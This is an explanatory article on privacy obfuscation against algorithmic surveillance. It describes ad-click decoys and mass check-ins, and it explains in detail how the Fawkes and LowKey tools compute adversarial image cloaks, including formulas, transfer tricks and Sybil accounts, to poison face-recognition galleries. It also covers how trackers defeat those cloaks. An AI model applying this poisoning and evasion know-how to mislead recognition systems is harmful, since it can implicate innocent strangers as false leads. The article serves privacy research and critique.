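# Obfuscation tools against algorithmic surveillance: adversarial images, random ad-clicking and collective geotagging

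## What is obfuscation, and what systems is it used against?

Obfuscation is a way of protecting privacy by feeding false or misleading data to whoever is watching. People who use it can still be observed and keep using the service, but some of the data collected about them is wrong. Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, changes the pixels of a selfie very slightly before the user posts it. Friends see the same face, but a face recognition model, if the trick works, matches it to somebody else. AdNauseam, a browser extension, hides the ads on each page and clicks on them in the background. In the autumn of 2016, more than a million Facebook users checked in at the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota, the scene of a protest against an oil pipeline, though nearly all of them were somewhere else. The trackers in these cases, meaning whoever collects the data and draws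 conclusions from it, are a face search company, an advertising network and a police force.

The term "obfuscation" comes from the media scholar Finn Brunton and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Their 2011 paper, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, describes people who put out "misleading, false, or ambiguous data" to confuse an adversary, or just to make separating the bad data from the good slower and more expensive. Their 2015 book, *Obfuscation: A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest*, defines it more briefly as the "deliberate addition of ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" to hamper surveillance.

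The practice is much older than the name. According to Ethan Zuckerman's write-up of a talk at MIT, Nissenbaum gave the example of wartime bomber crews who dropped foil-backed paper so that radar showed dozens or hundreds of targets instead of one plane. Shoppers obscure a supermarket's records in a similar way when they swap loyalty cards. An early online case is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum and the programmer and artist Daniel Howe released in 2006, after the US Justice Department demanded search records from Google. It sends invented queries to the search engine along with the user's real ones.

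### Why add data instead of withholding it?

In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that most data collection in democratic countries is voluntary in theory, but argue that refusing it is impractical. A person who refuses loses access to many kinds of credit and insurance, pays more for groceries and waits in the cash line at the toll road. They add that users rarely know what a company collects or what it could do with the data. Brunton told Slate, in *How Planting False Digital Footprints Can Help You Regain Some Privacy Online* (2015), that users also can't know where their data will go if the company fails and someone buys its assets. People in this position can't leave the service or bargain with the company, but they still control the data they provide.

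How much this argument justifies depends on who is watching. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a critical review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that it conflates political and commercial surveillance, when the case for obfuscation is strong against a state but much weaker against Netflix: "Targeted advertising is not targeted killing." The distinction is fair, but governments also use commercial data. US immigration authorities buy phone location data from commercial brokers, according to *clearview*, a series of Techdirt posts by Cushing and Masnick.

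Other privacy tools mostly reduce the data a tracker can use. A blocker stops the browser from contacting the tracker. Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. Nissenbaum has worked on an encryption tool called Cryptagram, which turns a photo into a black-and-white pattern that only people with the password can turn back. Deletion removes data the tracker already holds, if the tracker cooperates. Obfuscation leaves the tracker with as much data as before, or more, and relies on some of it being wrong.

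Obfuscation offers weaker protection than tools such as cryptography. *Encryption as protest* (Dissent, 2014) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who observes that his field intends its privacy tools to be "bullet-proof" against an adversary. Fake searches don't meet that standard, but obfuscation works where the stronger tools can't. A search engine has to read a query to answer it, and a crawler can copy any photo that strangers can see. Brunton calls obfuscation a supplement to cryptography and other privacy tools, though the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. He and Nissenbaum count Tor, a browser that mixes each user's traffic with other people's, among their examples. But Tor hides who is searching, while TrackMeNot obscures only what that person wants to know.

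### Where the false data goes in

Surveillance of all three kinds runs through the same five steps.

| Step | Face search company | Ad network | Police watching a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Copies photos from public web pages | Receives a request whenever a page containing its code loads | Gathers public posts that give a location |
| Link to a person | Keeps the web address and profile name with each photo | Files the request under a browser or device identifier | Notes the account behind each post |
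| Learn or index | Turns each face into numbers and stores similar faces together | Sorts the visits and clicks into subjects | Filters posts by area, time and keyword |
| Infer | Finds stored faces close to a new one | Estimates what the user is interested in | Estimates who is there, and how many |
| Act | An investigator follows up the lead | An advertiser bids to show an ad | Officers question, follow or arrest someone |

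Users take part only in the first step, so all the false data enters there and causes errors in later steps. The system stores an altered selfie in the wrong place in its index. False ad clicks distort the interest profile, and false check-ins distort the estimate of who is at the protest. None of the three breaks the link between the data and a person. The selfie is still on a page with the user's name on it, the clicks still come from the user's own browser, and the check-in comes from a real account. The tracker therefore has the right person but the wrong facts about them, roughly the reverse of what Tor achieves.

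### Facial lookup

Facial lookup identifies the person in a photo, called the probe, by comparing it with a large collection of labelled photos, called the gallery. Light, angle and age change the pixels of a face, so comparing photos pixel by pixel would be useless. The system first passes each photo through a feature extractor, a trained network that turns a face into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Photos of the same person get embeddings that are close together.

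Write $f$ for the feature extractor, $p$ for the probe and $g_1, \dots, g_n$ for the gallery photos. The system measures the distance between $f(p)$ and each $f(g_i)$, and returns those photos for which

$$d\big(f(p), f(g_i)\big) < \tau,$$

nearest first, where $\tau$ is a cut-off that the operator chooses. If nothing falls inside the cut-off, the search comes back empty. The names come from the web pages on which the gallery photos appeared.

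Clearview AI, a New York company that sells this service to police forces, governments and armies, is unusually well documented because its system has been examined in court. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) reproduces a British court's findings on the system, which rest on evidence from Clearview's general counsel. Automated programs copy images from the public web and discard those without a face. Clearview stores each remaining image with its embedding, its web address and any accompanying text, such as the name on a social media profile. A client uploads a probe image and gets back at most 120 results, each marked with a coloured circle, green for a very close likeness and amber for a weaker one. Clearview gives no percentage and leaves the client to decide whether two photos show the same person.

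The court also found that Clearview's programs do not get past passwords. Clearview's own crawler obeys the file that websites use to turn crawlers away, but some of the contractors that supply it with images ignore that file. So withholding a photo works against Clearview if it is behind a login and nobody else posts a copy.

Clearview's gallery held over 20 billion images in October 2022. By mid-2024 it held 50 billion, and police had run two million searches, Clearview's chief executive told Biometric Update for *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. The company now advertises more than 70 billion images in its Biometric Update profile, *Clearview AI*. That is over eight images for every person alive, though they are spread very unevenly. Many people who start altering their photos today therefore already have unaltered ones in the gallery.

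Clearview AI's service is cheap by the standards of government software. US Customs and Border Protection agreed in February 2026 to pay $225,000 for 15 one-year licences, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI* reports that the agency says it takes no enforcement action based on Clearview's leads alone. Clearview is also testing InquiryIQ, an AI assistant that starts from a face match and searches the web for the person's addresses, employers, aliases and associates. Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, describes it as a prototype that the company has not released to the police.

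Regulators have tried to force Clearview to delete data, so far without much success. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £7.5 million in 2022. The Upper Tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the ICO had the power to do so, then gave Clearview permission to appeal that December, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview argues an order to delete data could end its business. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, puts the fines across Europe at about €107 million and complains that Europe regulates but does not enforce.

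PimEyes does a similar job for anyone who uploads a face. Its director, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Biometric Update, for *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025), that the service holds 3.5 billion "photographic indexes" and was about to add a search of online video. He also says PimEyes uses no biometric data and matches pictures on general qualities such as shapes, colours and contrast. If so, a tool that shifts a face's embedding would have no obvious effect on it. The claim is hard to reconcile with a New York Times test, summarised in IAPP's *Paid face search engine finds photos from across the internet*, in which the service mostly found the right journalists even when they wore sunglasses or a mask or had turned away from the camera. PimEyes excludes social media sites from its results, so it would miss many of the selfies that people alter.

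### Poisoning and evasion

Someone can interfere with a facial lookup at two points. Evasion means altering the input at the moment of recognition, for example by wearing printed glasses in front of the camera, without changing the stored data. HyperFace, a textile design by the artist Adam Harvey, is an evasion tool that presents face recognition software with many false faces besides the wearer's real one. Poisoning means altering the data that a system learns from or searches, so that it later makes mistakes on unaltered input. A person who posts altered selfies is poisoning the gallery of stored photos, hoping that an ordinary picture from a street camera will later fail to match them.

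Evasion has to work at every camera, every day, and the wearer is often conspicuous. Poisoning doesn't require people to do anything in the street, but it has to cover their stored photos. A lookup returns any photo similar enough to pass the cut-off, so a single good unaltered photo can be enough to make the poisoning fail.

The small change used for poisoning is called a cloak. It is hard for people to see but moves the image's embedding away from the person's true one. Clearview's feature extractor is private, so a cloak's designer has to compute the change against another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also misleads Clearview's.

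### Interest profiles and watched places

An ad network can follow one browser from site to site because it places ads on many unrelated websites. When a page loads, the network's code makes the browser contact the network's server. Science 2.0's *Obfuscation* explains that this code can be as small as one practically invisible pixel. The request includes the page's address, some details of the browser and device, and usually a cookie, an identifier the network stored there on an earlier visit. The network groups requests with the same identifier, sorts the pages by subject, and produces a list of likely interests on which advertisers can bid. A click is stronger evidence of interest than a visit because people rarely click. Zuckerman notes that for most users, the click rate on banner ads is a tiny fraction of one percent. AdNauseam's clicks are therefore recorded among the most informative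 data the network has.

Police can search social media to find out what is happening at a place. A public post may carry coordinates from the phone, a location the author picked from a menu, or just a place name in the text. Monitoring software collects posts that fall within an area or match a name. An officer can then look at the accounts, their photos and their friends, and run a face from a photo through a face recognition search. Biometric Update reported in August 2026, citing newly disclosed court records, that US federal agents had used Clearview as part of a wider undercover operation to surveil protests. A check-in is weaker evidence than the rest, since the user only picks a place from a list. The phone's own log of nearby base stations is far stronger evidence, and a false check-in doesn't change it.

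False clicks, searches and check-ins are decoys meant to hide or dilute the real ones. They depend on what Howe, in *Surveillance Countermeasures*, calls indistinguishability, which is how hard it is for the tracker to tell them from real behaviour. With a cloak, the user posts a single misleading picture instead of hiding a real one among decoys.

### What counts as working

According to Zuckerman, when people ask Nissenbaum whether obfuscation works, she answers, "Works for what?" Her reply makes sense because a tool can do one thing well and another badly. Howe offers a usable way of dividing the question, though as a developer of both AdNauseam and TrackMeNot, Howe is hardly a neutral judge.

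The simplest aim of obfuscation is to protect the user. This was the only purpose of radar chaff, which worked if the gunners lost the plane. An image cloak has mainly the same aim, and it works if the tracker fails to identify the user.

Another aim, which Howe calls subversion, is to degrade the tracker's data for everyone. If enough clicks are false, advertisers may stop trusting the network that charges for them, and people who have never heard of AdNauseam benefit too. Howe argues that even a little extra noise could be expensive, because cleaning and preparing data already takes up as much as 80 percent of the time in data-mining projects. That figure comes from an analyst who asked whatever groups of colleagues he met, and it could equally suggest that these companies are used to dirty data and have the staff to deal with it.

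Obfuscation can also be a form of protest or expression. ScareMail, an extension by the artist Ben Grosser, adds a nonsense story full of words like "plot" and "facility" to every outgoing email, as a comment on the US National Security Agency's searches. Howe concedes that the agency could easily spot and remove these stories and that the tool does little to protect anyone. Zuckerman similarly considers AdNauseam good at starting an argument about advertising but not very effective against it.

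The aims of obfuscation can conflict. A tool with undetectable decoys would protect its user very well, but, as Howe points out, the tracker would not know that anyone was objecting. If an ad network detects AdNauseam and discards every click from its users, those users escape profiling, as many of them wanted, but the network's data about everyone else is unaffected.

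## How does a cloaked photo mislead a facial lookup?

Fawkes, a University of Chicago program, gives a person's stored photos misleading embeddings, so a lookup can fail even when the new photo is uncloaked. Shan, Wenger and colleagues presented it in *Fawkes* at a security conference in August 2020. By May 2022, when its developers last updated it, people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026).

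With Fawkes, the cloaked pictures are in the gallery and the probe is an uncloaked photo. BGR gets this backwards, explaining that a system won't recognise users when it compares their cloaked pictures with older photos of them. That would be evasion, and it would help only if somebody uploaded the cloaked picture as the probe.

Shan and colleagues assume that the user has an ordinary laptop and a feature extractor, which may differ from the tracker's. They assume that the tracker copies photos from the web, which excludes Facebook because it has the originals. They also assume that the tracker wants to recognise many people and has no special interest in this user. Someone determined to find a particular person could hire a private detective, and cloaking photos would not prevent that.

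### Choosing a target and computing the cloak

Fawkes picks another person, the target, and alters the user's photos so that their embeddings move towards those of the target's photos. Shan and colleagues chose this method over the ideal of moving each embedding as far as possible from its true position. Embeddings respond to pixels in such a complicated way that a search without a target is slow. Such a search can also produce an embedding far from any normal one, which a tracker could spot as an anomaly.

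Call the user Alice. Fawkes draws $K$ people at random from a public collection of labelled faces, averages the embeddings of each person's photos, and chooses the target $T$ by the rule

$$T = \underset{k=1,\dots,K}{\arg\max}\ \min_{x \in X_A}\ d\big(f(x), C_k\big).$$

Here $X_A$ is the set of photos Alice wants to post, $f$ is her feature extractor, $C_k$ is the average embedding of candidate $k$, and $d$ is straight-line distance. The inner minimum is the distance from a candidate to the nearest of Alice's photos, and the outer maximum selects the candidate for whom that distance is largest. If Alice has photos at (0,0) and (1,0), a candidate at (0,6) is 6 from the nearest photo and a candidate at (10,0) is 9 away, so Fawkes picks the second. In the paper's illustration, the user is Gwyneth Paltrow and the target is Patrick Dempsey.

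Fawkes then computes a separate cloak for each photo by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ d\big(f(x_T),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{DSSIM}(x,\, x+\delta) < \rho.$$

The photo to protect is $x$, and $x_T$ is a photo of the target that Fawkes picks at random. The cloak $\delta$ lists the amounts to add to or subtract from the pixels, so Alice posts $x+\delta$. The perceptual budget $\rho$ is the largest visible difference that Fawkes allows. Fawkes gets as close to the target as it can within that limit, rather than looking for the smallest change that would work.

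DSSIM, the structural dissimilarity index, estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and is zero for identical ones. Shan and colleagues set the budget at 0.007, which looks cautious, since earlier researchers had described values of up to 0.2 as imperceptible. Even so, when the New York Times covered Fawkes in August 2020, it described pictures with obvious distortions. The University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* attributed these partly to unusual photos in a public dataset and reported that the team had updated the program. *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications* (Janssen and Carton, 2021) lists the budgets in a later release as 0.002 at the lowest level of protection, 0.005 in the middle and 0.008 at the highest.

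A hard limit is awkward to handle in a step-by-step search, so Fawkes replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\ d\big(f(x_T),\, f(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda \cdot \max\big(\mathrm{DSSIM}(x,\, x+\delta) - \rho,\ 0\big).$$

The penalty is zero while the cloak stays within budget and grows in proportion to any excess, at a rate set by $\lambda$. Suppose the budget is a DSSIM of 0.007. One possible cloak leaves the photo 1 unit from the target with a DSSIM of 0.009, and another leaves it 3 units away with a DSSIM of 0.006. With $\lambda = 500$, the more visible cloak is chosen because it scores $1 + 500 \times 0.002 = 2$, lower than the fainter one's 3. With $\lambda = 2000$, it scores 5, so the fainter one is chosen. A very large $\lambda$ therefore has the same effect as the hard limit.

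The program searches by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. A face image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. At each step the program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each value would reduce the expression above, and adjusts it accordingly. Shan and colleagues ran 1,000 steps per photo. The changes are tiny, but they all push the embedding in the same direction, so their effects add up. A person may therefore notice no difference even though the embedding has moved a long way.

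Each photo has its own target photo and therefore its own cloak, so the tracker can't find one pattern and subtract it from all of them. Alice also has to keep uncloaked photos of herself offline and remove her name from the ones that friends post.

### An example in two dimensions

According to *Disrupting Machine Learning* (Evtimov, 2021), real embeddings have 128 or 512 numbers, but two are enough to show what happens. Suppose the feature extractor places clean photos of Alice near (0,0) and a photo of a stranger, Bob, at (3,0). Alice posts only cloaked photos, which land near (10,0), close to her target. The tracker copies them and stores them under her name.

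A street camera now takes a clean picture of Alice, with the embedding (0.5,0). Bob's photo is 2.5 away from it and Alice's stored photos are 9.5 away. The nearest photo is Bob's, so the lookup returns Bob's name. This happens whether or not the tracker has any photos of the target.

That is the outcome if the tracker always returns the nearest face. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey by members of the Fawkes team, assume a cut-off $\tau$ as well, and the result then depends on its size:

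| Cut-off | Stored photos inside it | What the tracker gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | No match |
| 4 | Bob (2.5 away) | Bob |
| 12 | Bob (2.5 away), Alice (9.5 away) | Bob first, then Alice |

Alice is equally safe with a cut-off of 2 or 4, but a cut-off of 2 returns no match, while a cut-off of 4 makes Bob a lead in an investigation that has nothing to do with him. The loosest setting is bad for both of them. A cloak that only pushes Alice from first place to second or tenth doesn't protect her from an investigator who reads the whole list of results, as Clearview's clients can. To protect her, either her cloaked photos must fall outside the cut-off or enough strangers' photos must be closer to the probe than hers.

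Shan and colleagues mostly considered a slightly different tracker, which trains a model to sort faces into a fixed set of names. Such a model divides the space of embeddings among the names and always outputs one of them. It would assign the region around (10,0) to Alice and the region around (0,0), where her real face belongs, to Bob. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, consider this less typical of large-scale face recognition, where the tracker doesn't know the full set of names in advance. They test cloaks against a nearest-photo search instead. The difference between the two trackers matters a great deal once a few of Alice's photos are uncloaked, but hardly at all while every one is cloaked.

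### Why cloaks must transfer

The example assumes that Alice has the tracker's own feature extractor, which a company like Clearview keeps private. Suppose her cloak has only a weak effect on the tracker's extractor, which places her posted photos at (2,0) instead of (10,0). They are then 1.5 away from the street camera's picture, closer than Bob's at 2.5, so the lookup finds her. Bob's would be the nearest only if the extractor placed hers beyond (3,0).

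Shan and colleagues computed cloaks with one extractor, then ran the cloaked photos through another with a different design and different training photos. The embeddings moved only slightly towards the target.

Their remedy was to compute the cloaks on a more robust extractor. An ordinary extractor reacts to faint pixel patterns that are meaningless to people and often have no effect on other extractors. Adversarial training removes much of this sensitivity by repeatedly computing small image changes that cause the model to make mistakes and training it to answer correctly anyway. To move the embedding of a model trained this way, a cloak has to change features that other models also depend on, so it is more likely to transfer to them.

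*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), a study of attacks in general, traces transfer mainly to how vulnerable the attacked model is and how complex the model used to prepare the attack is. Shan and colleagues inferred from this work that a robust model should produce more universal changes.

Later experiments on ordinary image classifiers support them. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) altered 1,000 photos from a standard collection so that a model would put each one in a particular wrong category, then showed them to other models. When they prepared the changes on a normally trained network, 40.0 percent succeeded against a network called VGG16 and only 3.9 percent against ViT, which has a quite different design. With a slightly robust version of the same starting network, the figures rose to 78.8 and 33.4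 percent.

With stronger adversarial training, success against VGG16 fell back to 62.4 percent, though it rose slightly against ViT. Springer and colleagues suspect that a very robust network ignores many features that ordinary networks still use, so changes prepared on it leave those features alone. They also found that changes that altered a network's internal representations in a chosen way carried over well from slightly robust networks and poorly from ordinary ones. These representations are the counterpart of a face embedding, so this result comes closest to Fawkes, whose cloaks aim at a chosen embedding. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) likewise reports that a robust starting model helps only a little when the attacker will accept any wrong answer, but much more when the attacker wants a specific one.

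### What Fawkes achieved in 2020

Fawkes was originally tested against the face recognition systems of 2020, and newer or specially trained models have since defeated both Fawkes and its rival LowKey. The original results still show what a cloak can do against an unprepared tracker.

Shan and colleagues trained four feature extractors, using two large face collections and two network designs. For each test they picked one public figure to play the user, cloaked that person's photos, and built a tracker's model that could recognise everybody in the collection, which held 65 people in one case and several hundred in the other. They measured the protection rate, the share of unaltered photos of the user that the tracker fails to identify correctly.

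When the user and the tracker had the same extractor, the protection rate was 100 percent at the budget of 0.007. The researchers then computed cloaks on adversarially trained extractors and tested all 32 combinations of user's extractor, tracker's extractor and collection. The protection rate was 100 percent in 27 of these, and the lowest was 95 percent. It was also 100 percent when the tracker trained a model from scratch on a collection that included the cloaked photos.

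They also tested three commercial services. One member of the team supplied 82 good photos with varied lighting, poses and expressions. The researchers uploaded 50 to each service as labelled pictures and used the other 32, unaltered, as probes. They repeated the test with uploads that were clean, cloaked using an ordinary extractor, and cloaked using a robust one.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
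|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The figures are protection rates. The middle column shows how much the outcome depended on transfer, because the same kind of cloak protected completely against Microsoft and not at all against Face++, a Chinese service that its makers advertise as highly resistant to attack. Fawkes was designed for services with a training step, such as Microsoft's. Amazon's works more like a lookup, scoring the similarity between two photos and reporting a match above a threshold.

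The test used only 32 photos, so the 34 percent for Amazon is 11 photos. All 32 showed the same person, so even the perfect scores give little idea of how Fawkes would do on other faces.

Alice's protection depends on the tracker's model including other people, such as Bob. In another of the 2020 experiments, Shan and colleagues reduced the number of people in the model. The protection rate was above 99 percent with more than six people but fell to 68 percent with only two. In the two-dimensional example, this is like removing Bob and leaving one other person, at (30,0). The camera's picture of Alice is then 29.5 away from that person and 9.5 away from her own cloaked photos, so the tracker identifies her. This is unlikely with a gallery of billions of photos, but it might happen with a shop or an employer that has a short list of faces.

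### Uncloaked photos and Sybil accounts

In all these tests the tracker had only cloaked photos of the user. Few people could limit a tracker to cloaked photos, since employers, newspapers and friends also post uncloaked ones.

When more than 15 percent of the user's photos in the tracker's training data were uncloaked, Fawkes's protection rate dropped below 39 percent. Shan sounded more hopeful when he told the University of Chicago that Fawkes works as long as cloaked images outnumber uncloaked ones, and advised people who already have many photos online to post more cloaked ones. At 15 percent, though, cloaked photos outnumber uncloaked ones by more than five to one. Evtimov tested a simpler defence, in which users push their photos away from their true position without aiming at a target. Fairly small changes were enough if users controlled every photo of themselves in the gallery, but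 protection became drastically worse if they controlled only some.

Posting more cloaked photos might help against a model that learns one region for each name, since they could pull the region towards them. It doesn't help against a nearest-photo search. If one clean photo of Alice is at (0,0), 0.5 away from the camera's picture, adding a thousand cloaked photos at (10,0) doesn't change that distance.

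Shan and colleagues proposed a better answer, which they named after the Sybil attack, a security term for the use of false identities. Alice opens a second account under another name, say Carol, and fills it with pictures of somebody else. These can come from public sources, from a friend or from a program that generates faces. Fawkes then cloaks Carol's pictures with Alice as the target. If $x_C$ is a picture of Carol and $x$ is a clean photo of Alice, it solves

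$$\min_{\delta}\ d\big(f(x),\, f(x_C+\delta)\big)$$

within the same visual budget. To a person, the result still looks like Carol, but its embedding lies where Alice's real face belongs. The tracker's model now finds two names competing for the region around (0,0) and has to draw a boundary between them, and some of Alice's clean photos end up on Carol's side.

Shan and colleagues reported that one Sybil account gave a protection rate of at least 80 percent even when half of the user's photos were uncloaked. The rate was over 87 percent when fewer than 31 percent were uncloaked, and rose another 5.5 percent when the user posted twice as many Sybil pictures. These figures depend on the user knowing the tracker's extractor. When the researchers made the Sybil pictures work on four possible extractors at once, the average protection rate was above 65 percent for the same share of uncloaked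 photos.

Sybil pictures do not move Alice's clean photos. Suppose Carol's picture is at (0.2,0) and Alice's clean photo is at (0,0). A camera picture at (0.5,0) is 0.3 from Carol and 0.5 from Alice, so Carol ranks first. But Alice ranks second, within any cut-off that lets most genuine matches through. This counts as a success if the protection rate considers only the top match. An investigator with a list of candidates would see both names, and Carol's pictures don't look like the person in the probe. More Sybil identities like Carol would push Alice further down the list. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) uses this principle in a scheme where users post altered photos to protect one another.

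### How LowKey differs

In January 2021, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues at the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy released *LowKey*, which they designed to counter facial searches. They objected that Fawkes was built for trackers who train a model on each person's photos, whereas the best systems compare embeddings from one large extractor trained beforehand. Users cannot influence that extractor and can change only the embeddings of their photos in the gallery.

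In practice the two tools meet at this point, and Wenger and colleagues class both as attacks on the stored photos. LowKey computes its changes quite differently, however. In slightly simplified form, it looks for the altered photo $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big\|f_i(A(x)) - f_i(A(x'))\big\|^2 + \big\|f_i(A(x)) - f_i(A(G(x')))\big\|^2\Big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x').$$

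The original photo is $x$, and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are $n$ different feature extractors. $A$ finds the face, straightens it and scales it to 112 by 112 pixels, as a face recognition system does before it computes an embedding. $G$ is a slight blur. The double bars denote the distance between two embeddings. LPIPS, like DSSIM, estimates how different two pictures look, but it compares the features that a trained image network extracts from them. The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily visible damage counts.

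LowKey has no target person and pushes the embedding away from its true position in whatever direction works. This is close to the ideal that Shan and colleagues had considered too easy to spot. LowKey also penalizes visible change rather than setting a fixed limit on it, so some photos look more altered than others.

LowKey sums over $n$ extractors to help a cloak transfer, or work against extractors it wasn't computed on. Fawkes computes a cloak on one robust extractor, while LowKey uses an ensemble of four ordinary ones and looks for a change that moves the embedding in all of them. The four combine two network designs with two training methods made for faces. Cherepanova and colleagues first altered the gallery photos with a single extractor and checked how often a tracker would find the right person among the 50 closest photos. The tracker succeeded in 0.4 percent of searches with that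 same extractor, but in 45.7 percent with a larger extractor of another design. When they used the ensemble, the tracker succeeded in between 2.4 and 4.2 percent of searches with four smaller extractors that were not part of it. All of these extractors had learned from the same photos, though, which makes transfer easier than it would be against a company's private system.

A tracker might smooth every photo to remove fine noise, so LowKey also requires a blurred version of the altered photo to be far from the original. This favours broad, soft changes over speckles. When the researchers blurred the photos as such a tracker would, the top match was the right person in 13 to 23 percent of searches without this requirement, and in at most 1 percent with it.

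The commercial test was much larger than the one for Fawkes. Cherepanova and colleagues chose 100 of the 530 public figures in a standard collection, altered all of those people's gallery photos and used other, unaltered photos of them as probes. For Amazon they added a million photos of other people to the gallery. They also ran Fawkes, using its developers' code at the highest setting.

| Protection | Amazon, closest photo | Amazon, 50 closest photos | Microsoft, closest photo |
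|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 4.6% | 9.5% |
| Fawkes | 22.5% | 5.1% | 25.8% |
| LowKey | 99.4% | 97.6% | 99.9% |

The middle column is the strictest of these protection rates, since it counts a user as protected only if none of the 50 closest photos is of the right person. By that measure, Fawkes protected almost no one.

This is hard to reconcile with the 100 percent that Shan and colleagues had reported for the same two services. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the earlier gallery held only 50 images. But a bigger gallery should help a cloak, because it contains more people who could match the probe better than the user does, so size can't be the whole explanation. The scoring may matter more. In the earlier Amazon test, a cloak succeeded if it pushed the similarity below Amazon's threshold. In the later one, it had to put the user's photos further from the probe than other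 people's. Suppose a cloak moves Alice's photos from (0,0) to (2,0), and the probe is at (0.5,0). The probe is now 1.5 from Alice's photos, so the cloak passes a test with a cut-off of 1. But Bob, at (3,0), is 2.5 away, so Alice is still the closer match and the cloak fails the later test. The tests also used different faces, and the companies may have changed their systems in between. Neither paper separates these causes.

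Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge that both Fawkes and LowKey leave noticeable marks. Fawkes can add what looks like a moustache or lines on the nose, and LowKey changes the texture of the skin and adds spots. A gentler version of LowKey, with $\alpha$ raised from 0.05 to 0.08, gave less protection. Amazon found 17.2 percent of users among the 50 closest photos, compared with 2.4 percent for the original.

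Full-size pictures were harder to protect. In a test with ten people, Amazon still found the right person among the 50 closest photos in 32.5 percent of searches at the strongest setting and 94.5 percent at the weakest. With only five pictures of each person in the gallery, the rate at the strongest setting fell from 32.5 to 11 percent. The researchers suggest that users change their profile picture less often, and acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead the best systems without visible changes to the photos.

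## Can a face recognition company undo the cloaks?

A face recognition company can undo cloaks, sometimes just by keeping its software up to date. Hill (2020) reported in *This Tool Could Protect Your Photos From Facial Recognition* that Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had tried Fawkes on the company's app within weeks of the tool's release and found that it did not interfere. His test is weak evidence, because he was repeating an experiment in which Hill had uploaded cloaked pictures to Facebook to see whether it would still tag her. The cloaked picture was therefore the one being identified, whereas Fawkes is meant to work when the cloaked pictures are in the collection a company matches against. But Ton-That also argued that Clearview could train on cloaked photos to get better at reading them, and that Fawkes had almost certainly come too late, since the web already held billions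 of unaltered photos.

Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, rejected both arguments in a reply published by the University of Chicago's computer science department. He said training on cloaked photos would corrupt Clearview's model because the company couldn't know which of a user's photos were cloaked. He also said the billions of existing photos didn't matter, since almost all of them show other people and each user's cloaked photos would in time outnumber their old ones. In 2021 Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, a group from Stanford, Oregon State and Google, tested both claims, and their results favour Ton-That on each.

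### Who moves first

Until then, researchers had tested cloaks in what amounts to a one-round game. The user cloaks some photos, the tracker builds a model from them, and the model is tested on an uncloaked photo of the user. The user wins if the model gets the name wrong and the changes to the cloaked photos are too small to notice. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this the static game.

"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" argues that cloaking is a dynamic game with many rounds. In each round the user posts new photos, and the tracker adds them to everything it collected before. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the user can apply a better cloak only to new photos, because she can't alter the ones the tracker has already copied. The tracker can apply its new methods to every picture it has.

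Suppose Alice posts the cloaked photo $x+\delta$, a street camera takes the picture $p$, and the gallery also holds strangers' photos $g_1, \dots, g_n$. If the tracker returns only the closest match, Alice is protected against the feature extractor $f$ when

$$d\big(f(p), f(x+\delta)\big) > \min_{j}\, d\big(f(p), f(g_j)\big),$$

that is, when at least one stranger's photo is closer to the camera's picture than hers. Alice fixes $\delta$ on the day she posts. The inequality then has to hold for every extractor the tracker adopts for as long as her face stays recognisable, while the tracker needs only one extractor for which it fails. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that had learned a face at the age of 20 could still recognise it at 30.

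Once the tracker has an extractor that defeats all the cloaks made up to a certain date, it can build Alice's entry from photos older than that date and ignore whatever she posts later, so a better cloak won't help her. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore argue that cloaking does not lead to an arms race in which each side keeps responding to the other. Janssen and Carton compare the problem to encryption, where someone can record a coded message today and keep it until codebreaking improves.

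### Training on the tool's own output

A face recognition company can study the cloaking tools to obtain a feature extractor that works on cloaked photos. Fawkes and LowKey have to be public to be useful, so the company can run them on as many photos as it likes.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried this on FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 20 of these people as the user, one at a time. For each, they put 70 percent of the person's photos in the gallery, cloaked at the tool's strongest setting, and used the remaining clean photos as probes. The tracker returned the name on the closest gallery photo. With a standard extractor called WebFace and no preparation for cloaks, it misidentified cloaked users in 55 to 77 percent of searches, compared with 8 percent for everyone else.

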